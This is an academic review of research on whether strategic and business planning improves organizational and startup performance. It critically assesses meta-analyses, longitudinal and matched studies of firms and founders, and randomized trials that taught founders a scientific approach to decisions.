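In 1999, Brews and Hunt tried to settle the dispute between Ansoff and Mintzberg with data on the planning practices of 656 firms. Unlike the research on comprehensiveness, they studied formal planning directly. They found that good planning combined formal plans with incrementalism, especially in unstable environments. The need for formal planning and the direction of the relationship between planning and performance were the same in stable and unstable environments.

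This is evidence against Mintzberg's prediction, but it doesn't show that planning helps more where conditions are unstable. The environment affected how firms planned. Firms in unstable industries had better-developed planning abilities and plans that were easier to change. Grant had seen similar flexibility in eight oil companies, and Brews and Hunt found it in a much larger sample.

They also found that planning was associated with performance only in firms that had planned formally for at least four years. Managers may need that long to learn how to plan well. But firms that get nothing from planning are likely to drop it, and firms with poor results may not survive four years, so the long-standing planners could look successful even if practice made no difference.

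*Strategic Planning in Unstable Environments* (Brews and Purohit, 2007), a later survey of 886 firms in several countries, found that firms plan more as their environment becomes less stable. The increase was greatest in generative planning, which encourages new ideas, and transactive planning, which revises plans as people learn. Rational planning, the analytical kind, depended more on a firm's size. These results describe how managers respond to instability, and they would be the same if managers in turbulent industries planned mainly to reassure themselves, as Martin's argument about false comfort would suggest.

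### The largest meta-analysis

The best place to check whether planning helps more under uncertainty is in data that cover many environments. Hamann and colleagues had the largest such dataset, with 183 independent samples, 84 of which were not in earlier meta-analyses. After they corrected for crude measurement, planning correlated positively with performance, and the correlation was stable over time and across types of planning.

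In their summary for managers, they report larger effects for large firms than for small ones, for manufacturers than for other firms, and for organizations in highly uncertain environments than for those in stable ones. They also report larger effects in countries with high uncertainty avoidance, a measure of how uncomfortable people in a national culture are with ambiguous situations. A Japanese maker of school uniforms might operate in a predictable market in a country that scores high on this measure, so a finding about uncertainty avoidance is not evidence about unstable markets.

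The summary for researchers is more cautious. It reports evidence that the relationship between planning and performance is affected by uncertainty avoidance and by task interdependence, which is how far one part of an organization's work depends on another. It does not mention environmental uncertainty, firm size or manufacturing, although manufacturing is probably related to task interdependence because each stage of production depends on the one before. Hamann and colleagues add that the effects they identified depend on how researchers measured planning and performance.

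The two summaries can both be accurate if planning had a higher average correlation in uncertain environments but the difference was not statistically reliable, or disappeared when the analysis controlled for other conditions. Suppose that 40 samples of 100 firms came from uncertain environments and averaged 0.22, and another 40 came from stable ones and averaged 0.15. If true correlations vary as much within each group as they did in the 2019 meta-analysis, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × (0.032 + 1/97)/40), or about 0.046. The difference of 0.07 is about 1.5 times the standard error. If the environment had no effect, a difference at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in eight.

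Overlap between the conditions could also mislead. If studies of uncertain environments included more large firms or more manufacturers, planning would seem to help more under uncertainty even if uncertainty itself made no difference. The conditions are easier to separate with 183 samples than with the 26 studies Miller and Cardinal had in 1994, when they concluded that circumstances mattered little. But the larger pool doesn't solve the problem if most of the original researchers recorded only one or two of the conditions.

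Task interdependence has a clearer explanation, since coordination helps most when departments depend on one another. The cultural result also has some outside support, as the analysis of 54 results on culture and strategy found that analytical methods had their main advantage in countries with similar cultural traits. People there may put more effort into carrying out a formal plan, or they may rate an organization more highly for having one. The second possibility is hard to dismiss, because the effect of culture varied with how researchers measured planning and performance.

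Hamann and colleagues answer "Yes, it is" to managers who doubt whether planning is worthwhile in turbulent times, but their data support a narrower claim. Planning and performance are positively correlated in uncertain environments, and the correlation shows no sign of being weaker there than in more stable ones, which is evidence against the view that turbulence makes planning useless. Evidence that the correlation is stronger in uncertain environments is suggestive at best. These correlations don't show that planning caused the better performance.

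### Scenario planning and foresight

Mintzberg's criticism is strongest against plans built on a single forecast. In scenario planning, an organization instead works through several futures and asks what it would do in each. The hospital might consider a future in which the number of elderly patients doubles, one in which most of them receive care at home, and one in which the government closes small hospitals. It could then choose a building that would be useful in all three, or decide which early signs would lead it to change course.

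Evidence on whether scenario planning improves performance is much thinner than evidence on formal planning in general. Wolf and Floyd excluded it from their search for studies because it is a specific tool, not a planning process. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001), in *Does Scenario Planning Affect Performance?*, made one of the few attempts to connect it with company results. In two exploratory studies of British water companies and information-technology consultancies, they found some association between scenario planning and better financial performance. The companies chose whether to use scenarios, so the association could reflect better management rather than the scenarios. Regulated water companies and consultancies also face such different risks that a similar result in both would not show what the scenarios had contributed.

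*Corporate Foresight and Its Impact on Firm Performance* (Rohrbeck and Kum, 2018) improved on this by measuring foresight first and performance later. Corporate foresight is a broader practice that includes scenarios as well as systematic ways of spotting and interpreting early signs of change. In 2008, Rohrbeck and Kum compared how much foresight each company needed, given its environment, with how well developed its practices were. They then looked at the companies' results in 2015. Companies whose practices matched their needs were 33% more profitable than the average, and their market value had grown by 200% more, or three times as much.

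These differences are too large to attribute to foresight alone. The sample had fewer than 100 companies, and only some of them were well prepared, so a few fast-growing ones could account for much of the gap. Companies that were already well run in 2008 were likely to have both good foresight and good results seven years later. Companies that had failed or been taken over by 2015 had no results to compare. The measure also combines a company's practices with its surroundings, so it does not separate companies that practised foresight from those that did not. A company in a simple environment can count as well prepared while doing very little.

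Eisenhardt's fast teams kept alternatives open and planned for the worst case, which is some indirect support for considering several futures. However, they were making decisions due within months, and none of them needed a formal scenario exercise. Laboratory tests, unlike these two company studies, can separate the effect of the technique from the quality of the managers who choose it.

### Whether the results conflict

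Some of the apparent conflict arises because Fredrickson measured how exhaustively a firm would analyse one decision, while Brews and Hunt measured a firm's planning system. A company can hold a planning meeting every spring, review its targets every month and still make quick decisions with limited analysis, as some oil companies did when they bought other firms outside the annual cycle. Such a company would score high on formal planning and low on comprehensiveness. Fredrickson's result for forest products therefore doesn't contradict a positive correlation between planning systems and performance in unstable industries.

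Fredrickson and Mitchell found that comprehensiveness went with worse performance in an unstable environment, whereas later surveys by Priem and by Goll and their colleagues found that it went with better performance in dynamic ones. The forest-products industry, which Fredrickson and Mitchell studied, may have been less stable than the industries in the later surveys, or unstable in a different way. Forbes develops the second possibility, arguing that researchers have used instability to stand for two conditions that call for different responses.

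In the terms he borrows from decision theory, managers face uncertainty when they know the probabilities of the possible outcomes but not which one will occur, and ambiguity when they don't know the probabilities either. A hospital can use its records to estimate the chance of receiving more than 300 patients with broken hips next year, but it may have no basis for estimating the chance that a new drug will make surgery for broken hips rare. More analysis should improve its decision about hip patients, but may produce only more conflicting opinions about the drug.

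Real situations are seldom purely one or the other, so Forbes proposes that researchers measure both the quantity of information available to managers and its determinacy, or how clear its meaning is. He expects comprehensiveness to improve decisions only where both are high, as in an established industry of a few listed companies, where managers can read competitors' accounts and see which strategies are working. Information is scarcer in a new industry, where founders may not know who their competitors are. Film studios have plenty of data on past films, but its meaning is less clear, and experienced people can draw opposite conclusions from the same success.

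This distinction would explain several of the results. Atuahene-Gima and Li's ventures could investigate demand, but the technology they found uncertain may have been closer to ambiguous. Eisenhardt's fast teams concentrated on information with a clear meaning, such as cash and bookings, whereas Omicron's executives tried to forecast technical trends. Forbes did not test this explanation or try to reconcile the past findings, so it remains a hypothesis. A good test would compare industries that change equally fast but differ in how much clear information their managers have. If analysis helped just as much where information was scarce or contradictory, the hypothesis would be wrong.

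He also points out that most of these studies predict better decisions but measure firm performance. Regulation or industry structure can prevent a good decision from improving profits. Even a reliable finding that comprehensive firms do better in turbulent industries would not show whether they had made better decisions.

### Ordinary turbulence and one-off upheavals

Nearly all of this research concerns continuing turbulence. Researchers classify an environment by how much it has varied over several years, or by how unpredictable managers say it is. A firm in a turbulent industry has usually been through many changes, so its managers have practice responding to them and its planning process has had time to adapt.

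A one-off upheaval is different because it can happen in an environment that had looked stable on every measure. A hospital in 2019 might have had steady patient numbers for a decade, and its managers would probably have called its environment predictable. The pandemic then changed its work within weeks. We cannot tell from a finding about firms in dynamic industries whether the hospital's earlier planning would have helped it respond.

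Several studies cover periods of upheaval, but none isolates its effects. Rohrbeck and Kum's study period includes the financial crisis, but they compare only the start and end of that period, so their comparison cannot distinguish companies that planned well for the crisis from those that recovered afterwards for other reasons. The oil companies went through large price shocks, but all eight planned, so there were no non-planners to compare them with. Eisenhardt studied firms during a rapid industry shake-out, but they were young and had never operated in calmer conditions. Hamann and colleagues found a stable correlation over several decades, which suggests that crises did not make planning worthless, but an average over decades could hide a large change in a single year.

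To test this directly, researchers would need to know which organizations had plans before an event that few of them expected, and what those plans contained. They could then compare how quickly similar organizations responded and how well they performed afterwards. They would also need to separate plans that had anticipated something like the event from plans that had not, since planning might help by improving coordination even when the forecasts were wrong.

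## Studies that follow firms over time or match planners with non-planners

In ordinary conditions as well as in a crisis, researchers need to know who had a plan before the results came in. To separate the effects of planning from reverse causation and selection, some have recorded how firms plan and then followed them for years, while others have compared planners with similar non-planners.

### Who writes plans, and when

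There is evidence of both reverse causation and selection among small firms. *Small Business Planning is Sticky* (Mole and Goswami, 2025) cites a longitudinal study by Gibson and Cassar, which found that small firms often start planning after a period of growth.

Most research on founders concerns business plans, which describe a new firm's market, product and resource needs, and the growth and profit its founder expects. A founder may write the plan only once, often to raise money, whereas organizations do strategic planning repeatedly.

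Founders who write formal plans differ from those who don't. Brinckmann and Kim (2015) found that persevering, confident and well-educated founders were more likely to plan, as were those looking for finance. Greene and Hopp (2017), in *Are formal planners more likely to achieve new venture viability?*, measured some of these differences among 1,088 American founders. Seeking outside finance raised the probability of writing a formal plan by 19 percentage points, and two more years of education raised it by five. Founders who wanted their firm to grow as large as possible also planned more, while those who had put in more of their own money planned less. Education and the search for finance also predicted which ventures would succeed, so a simple comparison of planners with other founders partly reflects differences in schooling and ambition.

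Some founders plan because other people expect them to. Karlsson and Honig (2009), in *Judging a business by its cover*, followed new organizations and found that the pressure to write plans came mainly from universities and people who had studied at them. Banks and investors encouraged founders to write plans but did not use the plans themselves. According to Mole and Goswami's summary, the founders rarely updated their plans or looked at them again. If many plans are written for show, the average benefit of having a plan will understate what a founder could gain by using one.

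### Large American manufacturers

Capon and colleagues drew a random sample of 155 Fortune 500 manufacturers based east of the Mississippi, and 113 agreed to take part. Interviewers visited each firm for one to two hours and used more than 500 questions to describe its planning.

Returns on capital (profit as a percentage of the money invested in the business) were similar for the 70 firms that said they had a formal corporate plan and the 43 that said they didn't. But this was a poor test of whether planning helps. Only seven of the 113 firms had no longer-term plans at all, so at least 36 of the 43 without a corporate plan had plans of some kind, mostly in their divisions.

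Capon and colleagues then had several raters classify the firms by what their plans contained. Strategic plans dealt with where to put resources in the long run, while financial plans mainly projected trends and set budgets. The raters also separated firms whose headquarters had a real plan of its own from firms that planned only in their divisions. The table gives the results for 112 of the firms.

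| Type of planning | Firms | Average return on capital, 1977 to 1981 | Survived to 1986 | Survived to 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate strategic | 24 | 12.0% | 79% | 67% |
| Division strategic | 37 | 11.2% | 81% | 70% |
| Corporate financial | 33 | 10.5% | 62% | 39% |
| Division financial | 11 | 9.2% | 73% | 55% |
| No longer-term plans | 7 | 13.2% | 43% | 29% |

Among the firms that planned, returns ranked in the order Capon and colleagues had predicted. Together, the two strategic planning groups averaged returns about 1.3 percentage points higher than the two financial planning groups. The corporate strategic planners also had the steadiest returns. The order stayed the same after the researchers controlled for firm size, diversification, product maturity and industry. When they used a statistical procedure to form the groups, the results were similar but weaker.

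The differences in return were statistically significant, but the test treats the sample as a large part of a fixed population. It is therefore better suited to describing these manufacturers in those years than to supporting a claim about planning in general. The returns also cover roughly the same period as the planning, so the differences may have arisen because profitable firms could afford better planners.

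The survival figures are stronger evidence because they came later. By 1991, 42 of the 61 strategic planners had survived (69%), compared with 21 of the other 51 firms (41%). If the type of planning were unrelated to survival, chance would produce a gap this large about three times in a thousand. Capon and colleagues wrote that strategic planning appears to double the likelihood of long-term survival, although 69% is about 1.7 times 41%.

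Survival in this study meant remaining an independent company, so a manufacturer that a competitor bought at a generous price counted as a failure, as did one that went bankrupt. Low returns may also have attracted buyers, in which case profits in the late 1970s would partly explain which firms were still independent in 1991.

Firms that planned only in their divisions survived slightly more often than firms with corporate plans, among both strategic and financial planners. Capon and colleagues had expected an integrated corporate plan to be an advantage. The result doesn't support the idea that headquarters has to write the strategy, and the oil companies Grant studied were also moving planning out of headquarters.

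The contrast between the yes/no question and the detailed classification suggests that many surveys have missed a relationship between planning and performance because they measured planning crudely. But the detailed classification also has a problem, because raters who judge whether a firm's plans deal seriously with long-run choices are partly judging its managers, and good managers could have kept their firms profitable and independent without formal planning.

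The seven firms without longer-term plans had the highest average return, 13.2%, but this depended on one firm that must have earned about 30%. Without it, the average drops to 10.4%. The group's low survival rate also depends on a single firm. Two of the seven survived to 1991, and a third survivor would have raised the rate to 43%, the same as for the financial planners.

Capon and colleagues concluded that strategic planning can improve performance but isn't necessary for it. One firm that earns 30% without a plan is enough to show that planning isn't necessary. To show that it can improve performance, they would need evidence that the strategic planners would have done worse if they had planned differently, and their data can't provide that.

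### New firms in Sweden

In *Should entrepreneurs plan or just storm the castle?*, Brinckmann, Grichnik and Kapsa (2010) pooled the evidence on small firms and concluded that planning helped, but less in new firms than in established ones. They recommended that founders combine planning with learning as they go. Planning may help new firms less because they have no sales records to analyse, so their plans rest more on guesses. Reverse causation could also inflate the correlation between planning and performance more in established firms, because they have had time to grow before they start planning.

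Following founders from the beginning reduces this problem. Delmar and Shane (2003), in *Does business planning facilitate the development of new ventures?*, studied 223 ventures that a random sample of Swedish founders had started in the first nine months of 1998. Founders who planned were less likely to give up, and they developed their products and organized their firms sooner. A sample that included ventures begun years earlier would have left out founders who had already quit.

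Other researchers used the same Swedish survey and reached a different conclusion. In *Institutional forces and the written business plan* (2004), Honig and Karlsson followed 396 founders for two years and found no evidence that those with plans were more likely to become profitable. Honig and Samuelsson (2012) followed 623 founders for six years and found that neither writing a formal plan nor changing it improved the venture's performance. In *Data replication and extension* (2014), they extended the period to 2010, re-examined the earlier work and stressed how much the choice of sample could affect the results.

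Delmar rejected most of Honig and Samuelsson's claims as incorrect in *A Response to Honig and Samuelsson (2014)*, published in 2015. He listed their objections in *When the dust has settled* (2015). They had found his data hard to reproduce, questioned his choice of outcome, and pointed out that another paper had used the same data and a similar measure of planning but reached a conflicting result. They also argued that reverse causation was possible because of "tied events", which are events that the records give the same date. If a founder finished a plan and a product in the same month, the data don't show whether the plan came first.

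Davidsson's (2015) commentary linked the exchange to wider problems in how entrepreneurship researchers work. The findings conflicted less than they seemed to, because Delmar and Shane had measured early progress and whether founders gave up, while Honig and Karlsson's clearest result concerned profit. A plan could help a founder get organized without making the business profitable. The six-year result is harder to reconcile with a lasting benefit, since any advantage from an early start should have shown up in performance by then.

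Researchers from both sides later worked together on a replication, *Revisiting the influence of institutional forces on the written business plan* (2018). Hopp and Greene, who had found that planning helped in America, wrote it with Honig, Karlsson and Samuelsson. They reproduced the 2004 results exactly from the original file. They also asked three groups of doctoral students to repeat the study independently, using the survey data and the published description of the methods.

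The students had to make many choices that the original paper had not fully explained. Honig and Karlsson counted 57% of the ventures as profitable, but the students used different questions about profit and got lower figures. Their definitions of survival varied even more. One group counted 38% of the ventures as survivors because it excluded inactive ones, while another counted about 73%.

Despite these differences, all three groups found that formal planners were significantly more likely to survive. The 2004 estimate of this effect was positive but narrowly missed significance. None of the groups found an effect on profitability.

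Hopp and colleagues then checked whether the results depended on which other characteristics the analysis controlled for. With 17 control variables, each included or left out, there are 2¹⁷ = 131,072 possible regressions. The estimated effect on survival was positive in all of them. It was significant in 71% of the regressions on the original data and in 85% to nearly 100% of those on the students' versions. The effect on profitability was never significant.

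This rules out the possibility that the survival result came from picking a convenient set of controls. Traits that the survey didn't record could still explain it, because all 131,072 regressions left them out. Perseverance is an obvious candidate. Brinckmann and Kim found that persevering founders plan more, and such founders are also slower to quit.

Matching gave weaker results. One group of students estimated that a formal plan raised survival by 11 to 13 percentage points, and all of its estimates were significant at the 5% level. The other two groups estimated gains of 8 to 11 points, but only one of their eight estimates was significant at that level. Matching on the original data showed no effect. Hopp and colleagues called the evidence strong, which seems too generous for the matched results.

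The students' definition of a planner may also have exaggerated the effect. Honig and Karlsson counted only plans that existed at the first interview, but the students also counted plans that founders completed during the next two years. A founder who quits in the third month can't complete a plan in the eighteenth, so every late planner had already lasted some time.

Suppose planning has no effect and 40 of 200 founders start with a plan. Half of each group quit in the first year, leaving 20 planners and 80 non-planners. If 20 of those 80 then write plans and the researcher counts them as planners, 40 of 60 planners lasted the year (67%), compared with 60 of 140 non-planners (43%). The timing alone creates a 24-point gap. This could partly explain why the students found a clearer effect on survival than the 2004 paper did.

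### Whether survival is a benefit

Hopp and colleagues pointed out that "survival" is a misleading name for the outcome measured in the Swedish data. A venture counted as surviving if its founder was still trying to start it, whether or not there was a working business, so they thought "persistence" would be more accurate.

Persistence can help or hurt founders. For example, if 70 of 100 planners and 60 of 100 non-planners are still at work on their firms after two years, and 40 in each group are profitable, planning has kept ten more founders going without producing an extra profitable firm. Continuing may prove worthwhile for those ten if they need only another year, but if their ideas are poor, they would have been better off returning to a job with some of their savings left.

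Good planning might even lower survival rates. A founder who works out a restaurant's costs, sees that it can't make money and gives it up has gained a great deal from planning, but would count as a failure in these data. Survival is therefore weak evidence that planning helps unless researchers also know how the surviving ventures fared.

Greene and Hopp used data from interviewers who screened 31,845 Americans in 2005 and 2006 to find those who were starting businesses, then interviewed them again each year until 2011. Greene and Hopp excluded founders who had begun more than ten years earlier or had missing data, which left 1,088, of whom 269 had a formal written plan. They counted a venture as viable if its monthly revenue exceeded its expenses, including the salaries of owners who managed it, in at least six of 12 months.

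The paper reports the correlation between formal planning and each outcome. We can estimate the results for planners and non-planners before matching from these correlations and the overall share of founders who reached each outcome.

| Outcome | Founders with a formal plan | Other founders |
|---|---|---|
| Viable business | 33% | 18% |
| Still trying | 37% | 39% |
| Gave up | 30% | 43% |

Planners gave up less often than non-planners but were no more likely to be still trying. Nearly all of the difference came from more planners having viable businesses. At least in this sample, planning was not mainly associated with founders persisting in weak ventures.

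The Swedish and American results may differ because the studies measured success differently and followed founders for different lengths of time. Honig and Karlsson followed founders for only two years, and their measure of profit did not deduct managers' salaries, so a founder who worked unpaid could count as profitable. Greene and Hopp used a stricter measure over a longer period, which gave planners more opportunity to show an advantage. However, Honig and Samuelsson found no advantage in Sweden even over six years.

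### Matching American founders

The table still compares founders who differed in education, ambition and much else, so Greene and Hopp used propensity score matching. They matched founders on characteristics such as education, experience, growth ambitions, whether they sought finance, hours worked, team size and commitment to the venture. They then compared 184 planners with 170 non-planners who had been about as likely to plan. The remaining 85 planners had no suitable match, so the main result doesn't cover them.

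Within the matched groups, planners were 16 percentage points more likely to reach viability, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 25 points. Other matching methods gave about 11 points. Without matching, the gap was 14 or 15 points, so matching hardly reduced it and in the main analysis slightly increased it. This suggests that other differences between planners and non-planners don't explain the gap, but only if the recorded characteristics include the ones that matter most.

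In Greene and Hopp's further tests, the effect was about 14 points when founders judged for themselves whether they had an operating business that covered its costs, and 13.5 points when the venture also had to last until the final interview. But planners were only about five points more likely to make a first sale, and that difference was not statistically significant. Delmar and Shane had found that planners developed their products sooner, which would suggest a larger difference in first sales. Plans may help founders more with keeping costs below revenue than with finding a customer.

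Formal planners did 17 points better than founders with informal or unwritten plans, but only eight points better than founders who considered a plan irrelevant. If planning itself caused the benefit, we would expect informal planners to get some of it, and so to be closer to the formal planners than the founders who dismissed planning were. Both estimates are imprecise, so the difference between them could be due to chance. The founders who dismissed planning may also have had simple businesses that didn't need it.

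The most useful test measured how strongly an unrecorded trait would have to affect planning to undermine the main result. If matching worked perfectly, then in a matched pair of founders where one planned, each was equally likely to be the planner. An unrecorded trait, such as a talent for organization, could multiply one founder's odds of planning by a number called gamma. The result stops being significant at the 5% level when gamma reaches 1.7, which means the founder with the trait has a 63% chance (1.7/2.7) of being the planner instead of 50%.

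Greene and Hopp considered their result insensitive to such traits. They put the threshold at 1.9, but their figures show that this corresponds to the looser 10% significance level. A gamma of 1.7 is also not very large here. Seeking outside finance raised the probability of planning by 19 points, and a rise from 25% to 44% multiplies the odds by about 2.4. The test does assume the worst case, in which the trait almost completely determines who succeeds. An ordinary talent for organization would weaken the result less, so the result could well hold, but Greene and Hopp accepted that they could not rule out effects from unrecorded differences.

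Timing may be a problem here as well. Greene and Hopp classified founders as having no formal plan based on reports up to the final interview, so a founder who gave up early had less time to write one. If late plans counted as formal plans, some of the gap could have arisen in the same way as in the Swedish example.

### One British survey and three methods

Mole and Goswami show how much the estimated effect of planning can depend on the method. They used data from 2015 to 2023 from an annual British government survey of firms with fewer than 250 employees. They counted a firm as a planner if it had a business plan that it updated at least once a year, and they measured productivity as turnover per employee.

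They first compared the average productivity of all planners and all non-planners in each year. Planners were more productive in four of the nine years and less productive in the other five. Only two of the differences were significant at the 5% level. Non-planners were about 5% more productive in 2018, and planners were about 7% more productive in 2021.

For 2023 they also matched each of 2,631 planners with a non-planner that had similar recorded characteristics, such as size, age, exporting and use of bank finance. After matching, planners were about 9.5% more productive than non-planners, compared with a statistically insignificant 3.5% before. Firm size is a likely reason for the change. Planners were much more often medium-sized firms, which tended to have lower turnover per employee than firms with a handful of staff, so the raw comparison had put planners at a disadvantage.

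Finally, Mole and Goswami used fixed effects to compare each firm's productivity in the years when it had a plan with its productivity in the years when it didn't, after allowing for changes in characteristics such as age and size.

| Method | What it compares | Result for planners |
|---|---|---|
| Raw averages, 2015 to 2023 | All planners with all non-planners in the same year | Ahead in four years, behind in five |
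| Matching, 2023 | Planners with non-planners that have similar recorded characteristics | About 9.5% more productive |
| Fixed effects, firms with no employees | A firm's years with a plan and its own years without one | About 26% less productive, but uncertain |
| Fixed effects, firms with 1 to 249 employees | A firm's years with a plan and its own years without one | About zero |

Matching and fixed effects can give different estimates, as an example with two bakeries shows. Both are ten years old and have six employees, but one has an excellent manager and turns over £100,000 per employee, while the other turns over £80,000. The better-run bakery then writes its first plan, and a year later turnover per employee has risen by £2,000 at both. Matching compares the two bakeries after the plan and attributes the whole £20,000 gap to it. Fixed effects removes the lasting difference between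 them and compares only the gains, so it estimates that the plan had no effect.

In the fixed-effects regression, the coefficient on planning was -0.299 on a logarithmic scale, equivalent to 26% lower productivity. The regression also includes interaction terms that let the effect vary with firm size, so this estimate applies only to firms with no employees, although Mole and Goswami describe it as the average effect. For other firms, the effect is this coefficient plus the interaction for their size.

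The total is -0.299 + 0.304 = 0.005 for firms with one to nine employees, -0.001 for those with ten to 49, and 0.015 for those with 50 to 249, all practically zero. Mole and Goswami say that planning is more beneficial for these firms, but this is true only in comparison with firms that have no employees. The negative result for those without employees is uncertain, since its confidence interval runs from about 48% lower productivity to 6% higher. Self-employed people may also write a plan when they run short of work, in which case low turnover would have led to the plan.

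If good management explained the 9.5% gap, fixed effects would remove it, and the results for firms with staff fit that explanation. However, fixed effects can also hide a real benefit. The method estimates the effect of planning only from firms that start or stop planning, and most firms do neither. About 72% of planners still had a plan a year later and 83% of non-planners still had none, excluding three pairs of years in which almost no firm changed, probably because of a fault in the data. If a manager forgets to mention the plan one year, the firm appears to have dropped planning and then resumed it. Such errors make up a larger share of the apparent changes when real changes are rare, and they push the estimate towards zero. A plan that takes three years to improve performance would also look useless in its first year.

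In the matched comparison, Mole and Goswami do not report balancing planners and non-planners on industry or past productivity. Matching could therefore pair a wholesaler that plans with a care home that doesn't. In one of their regressions, firms in health and social care had less than a quarter of the turnover per employee of otherwise similar wholesalers and retailers. Such mismatches could make the estimate too high or too low, depending on which industries plan most.

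Mole and Goswami also identify a group of older, productive exporters, about 15% of the sample, as successful non-planners. But their coefficients, read in the usual way as log-odds, imply that about 42% of this group had an up-to-date plan, compared with 33% of the less productive group. The group is therefore a poor example of success through not planning, although many productive firms do manage without a plan, including nearly half of those in the top quarter for productivity in 2023.

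The estimates of 9.5% and zero can't both be the effect of planning on the same firms over the same period. A more convincing analysis would match firms on industry and several years of past productivity, then follow them long enough to see whether those that adopted a plan outperformed the others. Even then, the firms would have chosen when to start planning, perhaps because a new manager had arrived or a large order was coming. Mole and Goswami therefore call for randomized trials, which would assign firms at random to plan or not.

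## Experiments on how organizations make strategic decisions

Nobody appears to have published a trial that randomly assigned organizations to adopt formal strategic planning or do without it. The closest experiments gave founders different kinds of strategy training, sent consultants into firms, or put students through scenario exercises.

*Field Experiments in Strategy Research* (Chatterji, Findley and colleagues, 2014) explains why trials of whole strategies are rare. Top managers must agree to let researchers change how they run the firm, and few trials are big or long enough to measurably affect its performance. Like a survey, a trial would need about 540 firms to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.12. If only half the firms told to plan did so, the measured effect would halve and the trial would need four times as many firms, nearly 2,200. Chatterji and colleagues suggest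 smaller experiments on the processes that should lead to good performance.

Some trials have changed how whole firms are managed. In *Does Management Matter?*, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2013) gave large Indian textile firms free consulting, and productivity rose by 17% in the first year. Miriam Bruhn, Dean Karlan and Antoinette Schoar (2018) gave small and medium-sized Mexican firms a year of consulting and also found gains. But the consultants in India mostly introduced factory practices such as recording defects and tracking stock, and those in Mexico worked on whatever each firm seemed to need. These trials show that outside help with management can improve performance, but not whether planning contributed.

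### Teaching founders to test their ideas

In 2016 Arnaldo Camuffo and colleagues offered a course in Milan to the founders of 116 Italian startups, which they randomly divided into two groups. Both groups had ten sessions on the same tools, including customer interviews and the business model canvas, a one-page chart of a firm's customers, products, costs and revenue. Founders in the control group could use the tools however they liked. The others learned to work like scientists by stating a theory of why their business should succeed, deriving hypotheses that could prove false, testing them and revising the theory.

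A seller of consumer electronics who took a later version of the course theorized that customers don't care about technical details and only want their problem solved. If he was right, memory cards would sell better when he advertised them as a solution for a particular device. He tried this on some of his cards, and they sold much better than the rest.

Innovation Growth Lab, which supports experiments on business policy, lists the trial's results in its database. Over nine months, 49% of the founders with scientific training switched to a different idea at least once, compared with 21% of the control group. Slightly more of the trained founders gave up (40% compared with 35%). They were no more likely to earn revenue, but they earned more on average and earned it sooner.

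*A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined this trial with three new ones, for a total of 759 firms. The table shows the estimated effect of the scientific training compared with the ordinary course. "Major change" means a change in what the firm offers or whom it serves.

| Trial | Firms | Share that gave up | Major changes per firm | Revenue |
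|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 points | +0.26 | +€10,799 |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 points | +0.01 | +€1,517 |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 points | -0.47 | +€3,254 |
| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 points | -0.04 | +€12,228 |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 points | -0.05 | +€6,999 |

The most reliable result is that scientifically trained founders were more likely to abandon their projects. The effect was positive in every trial, and overall about 39% of trained founders gave up, compared with 29% of the others. The trained founders also stopped almost three weeks earlier on average.

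The original trial's clearest result, that the training led to more changes of direction, did not replicate. In the combined data, Camuffo and colleagues found instead that trained founders were 8.3 percentage points more likely to make exactly one major change and 3.7 points less likely to make more than two. They infer that the training makes founders' search more focused, and that the first trial had too few repeated changes to show this. The explanation is plausible, but they developed it after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested in a new trial.

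The revenue result is weaker than it looks. Camuffo and colleagues report a *p*-value of 0.03 for the €6,999 difference, but revenue varied so much (the standard deviation was €83,052) that a simple comparison of two groups of 380 firms would have a standard error of about €6,000. Chance would then produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about one time in four. Their lower *p*-value depends on grouping firms by instructor and type of training when calculating the standard error. A single firm whose revenue grew by €1.49 million also adds about €3,900 to the average of whichever group it was in.

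### Whether giving up is a good result

Camuffo and colleagues count giving up as a benefit because it saves founders from wasting years on bad ideas. In their model, a founder commits to an idea if its estimated chance of success is above some threshold. Otherwise the founder moves to another idea if they expect that one to pass the threshold, and gives up if they don't. Training can make giving up less likely by helping founders find better ideas, but it can also make giving up more likely by helping them notice more ways for an idea to fail.

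Suppose a founder will pursue an idea only if she thinks it has at least a 30% chance of success, and she gives her current idea 35%. After the course she notices two obstacles and lowers her estimate to 20%. She then switches to her next-best idea if she gives it a 40% chance, but quits if she gives it only 25%. Since trained founders gave up more often, Camuffo and colleagues conclude that the course's effect on founders' doubts about their ideas outweighed its effect on their search for better ones.

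More doubt will lead founders to drop good ideas as well as bad ones. To show that giving up helped, the researchers would need evidence that the abandoned ideas were worse than the ones founders kept, or that founders who quit went on to do something more valuable. The trials, which followed firms for 16 months at most, don't provide this evidence.

The result also contrasts with the studies of business plans, in which founders who wrote plans were less likely to give up. Persevering founders may have been more likely to choose to write plans, whereas random assignment spreads perseverance evenly across both groups. Writing a plan may also commit founders to an idea that testing hypotheses would encourage them to question.

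All four trials came from overlapping teams. FORRT, a project that tracks replications, lists the 2024 paper as the only replication of the original. A replication by a separate team, using its own instructors and measures, would be a stronger check.

### Firms with and without a settled strategy

*Making business model decisions like scientists* (Novelli and Spina, 2024) examined whether the training helped some firms more than others. It studied 261 British firms with fewer than ten employees, which received seven training sessions in London in early 2019. The place, year, number of firms and government grant all match the London trial in the table above, so the paper is a closer look at that trial and does not add independent evidence.

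Before the course, each founder estimated the probability of making a radical change to the business. Novelli and Spina treated a low estimate as a sign that the founder had settled on a business model. In their example, one imaginary fitness company has already decided to put small gyms in containers in residential areas, while another is still choosing between a gym van, personal trainers who visit customers at home, and neighbourhood gyms.

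On average, the scientific training had no clear effect on revenue, but the effect depended strongly on how settled the firm was. The percentages in this table follow from their regression coefficients.

| Founder's stated chance of a radical change | Effect of scientific training on revenue |
|---|---|
| 100% | -69% |
| 71% | -47% |
| 44% (the average) | -12% |
| 17% | +46% |

These effects are approximate because the regression used the logarithm of revenue plus £1,000. Novelli and Spina report 13% lower and 38% higher revenue for the last two rows because they read the logarithmic coefficients directly as percentages. The effect changes from negative to positive at a stated chance of about 37%, so it was slightly negative for the average firm.

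The London estimates also show how fragile the revenue result from the four combined trials is. The training's estimated effect on revenue was €12,228 when measured in euros, but slightly negative on a logarithmic scale, which gives less weight to a few very successful firms. Neither estimate is statistically significant.

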